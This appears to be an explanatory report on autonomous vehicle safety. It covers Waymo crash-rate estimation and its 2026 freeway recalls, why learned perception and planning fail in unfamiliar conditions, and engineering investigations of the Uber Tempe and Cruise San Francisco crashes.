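estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = E / (E + K)

Here E is the group's exposure, such as miles driven. K is large when each group's record is noisy, and small when the groups truly differ. A city with few miles gets an estimate close to the average of all cities, and its own record counts for more as miles accumulate.

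*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this to 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026. The rates in the table are much higher than Waymo's injury rates because they include every reported crash, even trivial ones.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Credibility factor Z | Blended estimate |
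|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. A city needs that much driving before its own record counts for half of its estimate, and even Phoenix has less than that.

An insurer and a safety assessor might use the result for Austin differently. Austin's own rate is the worst of the four cities, but the blended estimate puts it level with San Francisco and Los Angeles. An insurer can accept this because errors in different cities partly cancel out and premiums can change next year. Someone deciding whether driverless cars are safe enough for Austin would not want the other cities' better records to hide a bad record there. Austin's bad record may be partly due to an error in the mileage. The paper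 divided Waymo's recent miles among cities according to their shares of all its miles through 2025, which undercounts miles in a city where service grew late. Waymo had driven only about half a million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2024 and 21 million by June 2026, so it probably drove well over the estimated 7.3 million there in the study period.

A city with no miles gets a Z of zero, so the ordinary formula assigns it the average. The paper tries to improve on this by measuring how alike cities are. It divides seven cities into cells about 460 meters across and trains a small neural network on their roads, land use, population and past crashes. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin. A forecast for Boston then draws mostly on data from San Francisco.

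The forecasts are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The middle estimate for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 8.28. For Miami, it is 0.68, with an interval from 0.05 to 11.3. The middle estimates also look too low. Boston is the closest match to San Francisco, but its estimate is only a sixth of San Francisco's own rate of 6.98, a difference that is hard to explain.

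The likely reason is the way the model handles software. It estimates a separate effect for each version, a sensible idea that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have yet to try. Version 10 of Waymo's fifth-generation system probably did most of the driving, which would explain why the model's results imply that it crashed about 14 times as often as version 9. The paper describes how miles were estimated for each city but not for each version, and without those miles it is easy to mistake a version that drove more for one that is more dangerous. The forecasts for new cities appear to leave out version 10's large effect, which would make them too low.

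The paper's most useful result comes from predicting each city's crashes using only data from the other three. Applying one common rate to every city did far worse than any model that allowed cities to differ, which is evidence against assuming that a crash rate measured in one city holds in another. But the learned measure of similarity did no better than treating all cities as equally alike. Simulations in the paper suggest that it would take data from about twelve cities to detect any advantage. Waymo already serves about that many, so better mileage data could soon make the test worthwhile.

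### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 involved a new type of road, changing surroundings and several software updates. The company had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering the public rides on them in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Freeway service later covered parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

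Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. These were the first entries into closed work zones that Waymo reported. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided on a recall.

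The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The filing describes 13 entries into construction zones and mentions "other events" without giving a number. According to the filing, cars entered the zones sometimes because the software failed to recognize the construction and sometimes because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

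When Waymo first described the recall to NHTSA in mid-June, the remedy was still pending. The company began installing new software on June 16 and began returning cars to freeways on June 25. The update helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help.

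Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's next filing lists eight such events between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

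The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo updated its software that same day to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), citing the filing, reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones on November 9.

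On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The agency called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. By the time the order became public on November 17, Waymo had paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Its cars still served surface streets, and it kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

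Waymo filed two new recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers notes that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo told Reuters it was still working on a permanent one, according to Claims Journal. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries related to this recall. The second concerns hand signals from police and emergency workers at intersections, and it followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

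### From surface streets to freeways

In the spring of 2026, closed freeway lanes turned out to be hard for Waymo's software. This difficulty could not be seen in human crash rates, because most people understand a row of cones without effort and closed lanes therefore contribute little to those rates. Before that spring, an assessor could reasonably have argued that freeways were no worse than surface streets, since human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, and Waymo's cars had an excellent record on surface streets.

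Much of Waymo's advantage on surface streets also comes from situations that freeways don't have. Human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars did over the same distance, and collisions between vehicles at intersections account for 389 of these, or 46 percent. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48 percent, and those can happen on any freeway when traffic slows. Some skills, such as detecting vehicles and keeping a safe distance, probably carry over, but the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes on surface streets is a poor estimate of the reduction on freeways.

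The recalls show that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed in one kind of scenario, but not that they crash more often on freeways than people do, or more often than they do on city streets. The danger of each failure is also uncertain. The November filing counted 11 entries without a collision. Even if those entries were independent, they could rule out only a collision risk above 24 percent per entry, with 95 percent confidence. They probably were not independent. All 13 entries in the June filing fell on three days, which suggests that several cars running the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. A second or third car at one closure adds little evidence to the first.

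The June filings also don't give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Thirteen failures in 20 closures would mean that the cars could hardly handle closures, while 13 in 20,000 would mean that they rarely failed. Without that number for the months before and after June, nobody outside the company can tell whether the first repair reduced the failure rate. Before the cars return to California's freeways, the DMV wants Waymo to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Counts of the closures the cars encountered and of those they handled correctly, using the software Waymo plans to use, would help it meet that condition, but more miles on surface streets would not.

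## Why are failures of learned perception and control hard to predict?

Waymo's freeway recall involved failures of both perception and planning, because the software did not recognize construction and gave other hazards too much priority. A system that learns perception and planning from examples can score well on thousands of test scenes and still fail in one that human drivers would find easy, and it is hard to predict from the scores which scene that will be.

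### A detector has no complete specification

Engineers can specify what a car's brakes must do, such as stop the car from 30 mph within a set distance on dry asphalt, and test the brakes against that requirement. Nobody can write a comparable requirement for a pedestrian detector. "Report every pedestrian" is clear to a person, but the software receives pixel values and laser returns, and no known rule in those terms separates all pedestrians from everything else. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that tools for formally verifying simpler learned systems are hard to apply to perception for this reason. Without such a rule, engineers define the task through examples that people have labeled.

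Engineers usually test a detector on examples too, by setting aside part of the labeled data and measuring how often the detector is right on it. This works well for common sights but not for rare ones. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 test images show a wheelchair user at night. A detector that misses all ten loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Even if it detects all ten, its true miss rate for such images could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the test set has no such images, the score doesn't measure how well the detector handles them.

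Test images also tend to come from the same cities, seasons and sensors as the training images. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can come from the world, as with fog, or from the car, as with a scratched lens. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They find that public datasets of difficult driving concentrate on weather and mostly omit other faults. To help fill this gap, they released a tool that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data.

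### What weather and sensor faults do to a detector

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured how much worse several detectors perform under such conditions. They added simulated weather at five levels of severity to recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and also removed all data from some sensors. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more of the objects in a scene and falls when it reports objects that aren't there.

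| Condition | Cameras and lidar (BEVFusion-MIT) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Cameras only (DETR3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 66.9 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Night, worst level | 62.1 | 56.3 | 2.0 |
| Sun glare, worst level | 56.3 | 54.3 | 18.7 |
| Fog, worst level | 50.0 | 34.7 | 17.1 |
| Rain, worst level | 37.4 | 36.7 | 14.9 |
| Snow, middle level | 28.1 | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| Snow, worst level | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
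| All camera images lost | 56.2 | unaffected | 0.0 |
| All lidar data lost | 0.0 | 0.0 | unaffected |

The combined detector works well at night because lidar supplies its own light, but in heavy snow it does no better than the detector that uses lidar alone.

The most surprising result is that the combined detector's score falls to zero when lidar data is lost, even though the cameras still work and a camera-only detector that Zhang and colleagues trained scores 32.6. The combined detector had learned to depend on lidar, and its training never required it to work without it. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports a milder form of the same dependence. Every model tested lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar data than from corrupted images.

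Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem with a modified design and extra training in which a quarter of the samples had no lidar data and another quarter had no images. The score without lidar rose to 32.8. But when they repeated the extra training with only the images missing, the score without lidar was just 5.2. Training with one sensor missing had done little to prepare the detector for losing the other, so engineers can't assume that training a detector for the faults they anticipate will protect it against other faults.

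These scores depend on how well the simulated weather matches real weather. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on data from real snowfall in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and found that they detected cars better as snowfall increased. Canadian data showed the same trend. The falling snow itself made detection harder, since filtering it out of the Michigan data improved the scores by 6.7 percent on average. But cars in the heavy-snow scans returned more laser points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on the cars enlarged them and scattered more light back to the sensor, though they have not confirmed this.

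These tests scored only the detection of cars, and the results may not apply to pedestrians, who don't collect a thick layer of snow as cars do. A company that sorted its results by weather alone could overlook this difference and conclude from such data that heavy snow is no problem.

### From single frames to whole encounters

A car does not need to detect a pedestrian in every frame, because it sees the same person many times as it approaches. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians in single frames, and the car has ten frames in which to react. With the same single-frame accuracy, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the chance is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a given person either in every frame or in none, it is 1 percent.

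Real detectors fall in between, and even a small amount of correlation greatly raises the chance of missing a pedestrian in every frame. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to the detector, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and that the other misses are independent. The frame accuracy can still be 99 percent, but the chance of missing someone in all ten frames is now about one in 1,000, which is 10^17 times what it would be if all misses were independent.

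Whether perception errors are independent from one frame to the next depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, considers a detector that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain or snow interferes with the readings, each error can be treated as independent of the next. If the car's paint reflects badly, the error will recur in every frame because the paint doesn't change.

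Software that tracks objects over time bridges short gaps in detection, but it offers much less protection when the cause of the misses persists. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 1 percent chance of a miss, the chance of 14 in a row would be 10^−28. But a detector that cannot recognize the stopped car at all will miss it in all 14 frames.

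The same reasoning applies to several sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) imagines a car with one sensing system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar. If the two are independent and each fails with probability p, both fail together with probability p². The paper's figures imply that each fails once in 50,000 opportunities, so both would fail together once in 2.5 billion. Now suppose a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause they share:

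P(both fail) ≈ βp + p²

If β is just 1 percent, the two fail together about once in 5 million opportunities, which is 500 times the rate given by the p² formula. Making each system more reliable helps much less than the formula implies unless engineers also remove the shared causes.

Fog is one cause of perception failures. According to *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated fog, fog degrades cameras most, weakens lidar and leaves radar largely unaffected. *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that conventional lidar processing discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog. Radar is therefore a useful backup in fog, though it has its own weaknesses, such as false targets from reflected signals.

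Even if two sensors fail independently, the software that interprets their data can make similar mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found correlated errors even between neural networks that received different views of the same objects. Its experiments used simple three-dimensional digits, so they don't measure how correlated the errors from a car's cameras and lidar are. But they are a reason to measure that correlation before multiplying the two failure probabilities to estimate the chance that both fail.

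### How small planning errors grow

Many learned planners start with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy what human drivers did in recorded situations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed why a small error rate on recordings can become a large one on the road.

Suppose the planner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those the human met. If mistakes had no consequences, a drive of T steps would have εT of them on average. But a mistake can put the car somewhere the human never was, such as half a meter off center and pointing toward the curb. The planner has no examples to copy there, so in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Adding these up over every possible t gives an expected total of at most

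ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the time. With ten steps a second and ε of one in 10,000, the simple formula gives 0.01 mistakes in ten seconds, while the worst case is 0.5. Over twenty seconds, the simple formula's result doubles to 0.02, while the worst case quadruples to 2.

The usual remedy is to let the model drive, have an expert give the right action for the situations it reaches, and add these examples to the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proves that this kind of training can limit mistakes to growing in proportion to time. But steering and speed vary continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially even when the physical system is stable, although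 expert data with good coverage avoids this. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound less severely when a model chooses from a fixed list of actions. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo built a model that chooses from such a list, and they suspect that this limits compounding.

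These results describe what can happen, but robotaxis don't drift off the road within twenty seconds. Recordings of ordinary driving contain many small corrections for a model to copy. Compounding errors are a greater threat where recordings contain few recoveries, such as when a car has already entered a coned-off lane. Waymo's June update addressed this directly by making cars slow down in suspected construction zones.

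### Recorded data and closed-loop tests

Tests on recorded data can't show how a planner's errors compound, because every test scene starts from where the human driver was. In the simplest of these tests, the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds and is scored by the average distance between that path and the one the human took. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car follows its own plan, so its errors affect the situations it faces next.

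The two kinds of test can also give different results because there is often more than one good way to drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that scores on recorded data often penalize valid alternatives. A planner that waits behind a cyclist loses points if the recorded driver overtook. A planner can also score well by following the driver's path almost perfectly, even if it clips a parked car.

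Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Among seven planners, UniAD had the smallest average error on recorded data, at 0.73 meters, but the second-worst closed-loop score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 meters and the best closed-loop score. Overall, the size of a planner's error did not reliably predict how well it drove.

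A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, does much better. It still uses recorded scenes, but it checks whether the proposed path would hit something or leave the road, and whether it makes progress. Its ranking of eight planners had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight on recorded data but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also explain that the closed-loop score in this comparison counts slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

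Eight planners are too few to establish how far NAVSIM can be trusted, and closed-loop rankings also vary between benchmarks. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five planners. UniAD ranked first in closed loop, while a planner called VAD ranked first on recorded data. The same planner ranked last in both tests. Recorded data can thus identify poor planners with little effort, but it is a weak basis for choosing between good ones.

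### Cues that merely accompany the right action

A planner can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic example, in which a model is given a view of both the road and the dashboard. In recordings of human driving, the brake indicator is usually lit while the driver is braking, so the model may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule works nearly every time on recorded data but fails on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking.

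Simple scores can miss this kind of dependence. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) notes that the average-distance score changes little when researchers remove a planner's view of its surroundings, because the car's own motion accounts for most of the score.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) looked for misleading cues with a closed-loop experiment. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes one feature but keeps the same location and traffic, so the difference in performance shows the effect of that change. The 17 types of change include animals in place of pedestrians, cars parked at odd angles and unfamiliar objects blocking the lane.

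The clearest evidence comes from a simulated roadworks scenario, where a planner called PlanT 2.0 scored 100 out of 100 on the standard version. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large construction warning in the road, its score fell to zero. PlanT receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it can't have missed the obstacle. It had apparently learned to go around cones. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, seemed to rely on the main warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to zero when the researchers removed that sign.

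The models were also poor at stopping for objects that were not in their training data. In one test, a wall, usually printed with a full-size picture of a street, blocked the road. The scores of the four strongest models fell from nearly 100 to zero, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the wall as a solid surface. Their scores dropped only about 7 percent on average when the altered object was something to slow down for, such as a defaced stop sign or an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles.

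### Do language models help with unfamiliar situations?

Some newer driving models build on vision-language models, which are trained on large collections of images and text. A related type, the vision-language-action model, also produces driving commands. Developers hope that general knowledge from this training will fill gaps in the driving data. For example, a model trained on text about floods might avoid driving into one. Gerstenecker and colleagues included two such models, SimLingo and Orion. The table shows the share of routes that each planner completed successfully.

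| Planner | Main inputs | Standard routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (language model) | Front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −31% |
| Orion (language model) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −12% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −20% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24% |
| TCP | Front camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −20% |
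| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −32% |
| Hand-written rules | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −2% |

The seven learned planners performed 22.8 percent worse on average on the altered routes. Nearly all of these routes were possible to drive, as the hand-written rules showed once the researchers had extended them to cover the new situations. Orion's performance fell the least among the learned planners, but it failed almost half of even the standard routes. SimLingo did very well on the standard routes, but its performance fell more than that of any other planner that relied on sensors. When pedestrians were walking along the lane ahead, it collided in 87 percent of cases, and its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

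These results don't suggest that language training by itself makes a planner better at unfamiliar situations. They don't show that it makes a planner worse either, because SimLingo has a single camera and TransFuser++ also has lidar. The learned planners are all research models tested in simulation, and a company's system may behave differently.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested more directly whether such models respond to the real cause of danger. They trained five small vision-language models on videos of accidents and asked each to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. Then they hid parts of the video from before the collision. People mostly changed their decision only when the object that caused the accident was hidden. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 45.7 percent of cases when that object was hidden,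 45.7 percent when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 45.8 percent when a patch of background was hidden.

Some versions of the models also learned to write out, before choosing an action, what would have happened without the cause of the accident. This made them more cautious, but no more selective about when to slow down or stop. On videos of normal driving, the Qwen versions with this training chose to slow down or stop 61 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 25 percent for those without it. In a test made up only of accidents, this added caution would look like better judgment.

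The experiment could understate the models' real sensitivity to the cause, because a model whose output changes nearly half the time when only the background changes is unstable. The largest of the five models also had only about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

### Do larger models and fleets reduce surprise?

Developers have good reason to expect that more data and larger models will help. Baniodeh and colleagues trained a series of models of increasing size on 447,000 hours of human driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They then ran the models in closed-loop simulation and counted failures. The count fell as a power law in the computing used for training, plus a constant:

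failures = a × C^(−b) + K

Here C is the amount of computing, and a, b and K come from fitting the curve. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the failures above K. Within this family, models that scored better on recorded data also tended to drive better in closed-loop tests. Part of the disagreement between the two tests may therefore come from comparing planners with very different designs.

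The rare events that a large fleet records are especially useful for training. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that training on full scenes built from ordinary single-camera videos of rare events made a vision-language-action model significantly more robust in closed-loop tests. The fall in Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is consistent with this.

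But the power law measures only the total number of failures on one set of test scenes. It doesn't show which failures remain, or how a model would do in a kind of scene missing from the set. Those failures include both collisions that the model causes and driving that makes much more or much less progress than the human did, so the curve doesn't forecast crashes. More computing alone also cannot bring the count below K. Baniodeh and colleagues found a similar floor in the models' prediction error and could not tell whether it reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits in the data and in what the perception system passes on.

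A better test of how a system handles surprises keeps whole places or kinds of situation out of training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, takes a step toward this by separating test regions from training regions in 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities. *Fail2Drive* holds out kinds of situation instead, and good average performance was much less of an advantage there. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned planner on standard routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on altered ones.

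A growing fleet can also have more unfamiliar failures even as each mile becomes safer. If the rate of these failures per mile halves while the fleet's mileage triples, their number rises by 50 percent. More examples of a hazard do not guarantee that a car will handle it. The driving data in the Waymo study included freeways, construction zones and road closures, but within a year of the study's publication, Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes. The software in those cars may differ from the study's models.

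## Why are failures hard to explain and to repair?

After a self-driving car crashes or breaks a traffic law, engineers know which scene it failed in and can study what the software did there. But they may still not learn why the software did it, or whether a repair will work in a slightly different scene.

### How engineers diagnose an incident

A self-driving car stores what its sensors received and much of what its software calculated. As part of an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. NHTSA wanted the video synchronized with the paths that the software had predicted for other road users and planned for the car. It also asked for video of any help from remote staff and a short explanation of each decision.

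With records like these, engineers can work through an incident in four steps:

1. Put all the records on one clock, so that each calculation lines up with what was happening on the road.
2. Look for the first serious error, which may lie in perception, prediction, planning, the map or the advice from remote staff.
3. Run the software again on the recorded sensor data and check that it makes the same mistake.
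4. Correct one thing at a time, for instance by giving the planner the pedestrian's true position, and see whether the car would still have crashed.

Some failures have a simple explanation. After a Cruise robotaxi braked too late and rear-ended a bus at about 10 mph, the company traced the crash to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move.

The fourth step can mislead when there is more than one fault. If either of two faults was enough to cause the crash, the crash still happens when only one is corrected, so both look harmless. If the crash needed both, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks like the only cause. The method also requires intermediate results that engineers can read and replace, which a planner trained end to end may not have.

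A crash can even happen when every module meets its own requirements. Suppose engineers allow perception 0.3 seconds to confirm a new object, prediction 0.3 seconds to settle on its path, and planning 0.4 seconds to start braking. A car at 25 mph that uses all three allowances travels 11 meters before it brakes and another 9 meters before it stops, so it hits a pedestrian who steps out 15 meters ahead. Tests of one module at a time would miss this crash, because the car stops in about 13 meters if only planning is slow.

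### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records in detail how the software classified the woman and what path it predicted for her.

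| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
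| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, which was ample time to stop. But each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways toward the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one because, according to the NTSB, Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers.

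The planning software made things worse. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually and sound an alarm.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference this made. When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 meters from the woman. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit her, but at about 14 mph instead of 39.

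Other single changes would probably have helped as much. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed for the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. The operator had been looking down toward her phone for about five seconds, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

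The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. That is a reasonable judgment about responsibility, but engineers also had to repair the tracking and braking, since a driverless car has no operator to catch errors in them.

The record shows which label the software assigned at each moment, but not what in the lidar data led it to assign "vehicle" and then "bicycle". Uber did not need to know this to repair the software. The company changed it to keep an object's history when the label changes, which should help with any object the classifier labels inconsistently. Uber also removed the rule against hard braking when a collision is unavoidable.

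The car's system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, and Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She was badly hurt but survived.

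Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of the findings with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timeline with one from a separate legal investigation.

The Cruise car made its first questionable decision while the woman was crossing its lane, well ahead of it. The car sped up because its learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The forecast was correct, so it would have passed a test of prediction accuracy. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

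About five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment, but it sent the braking command about half a second later.

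The dragging had different causes. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after some collisions and pull over after others, depending on what they had hit, where and how hard. Exponent blamed software errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She was so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

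The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see that something was badly wrong, but the car was already moving. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a loss of traction.

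Exponent found no hardware or software that had broken down. It concluded that the interactions among the car, the woman, the Nissan and the surroundings made it impossible to name a single root cause. It also did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The public version of its report omits much of how the software worked, so outsiders can learn that the software lost track of the woman but not exactly why.

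Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the company changed how its cars detect collisions, and that with the new software the car would have stayed still on October 2. That repair addressed the dragging, but not the failure to foresee the first collision or the late braking before the second.

NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions. The agency closed the case after the recall, noting that Cruise had shut down and that none of its software was still in use on public roads. The repair was therefore never tested for long in driverless service.

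### Explanations from the model itself

Some driving models produce explanations for their decisions. An attention map highlights the parts of a scene that a model weighted most heavily. A vision-language model can write a reason, such as "slowing for a pedestrian".

Attention maps can mislead because weight is only part of the calculation. In a simplified form, the output of one attention layer is

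output = Σ aᵢ × vᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on region i of the image and vᵢ is the information the model takes from it. The map shows only the weights. Suppose a pedestrian has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 in the signal for braking, while a traffic cone has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The pedestrian then contributes 0.06 to the signal and the cone contributes 0.5. The map highlights the pedestrian, but the car is braking mainly for the cone. Real models stack many such layers, which makes any one map harder still to interpret.

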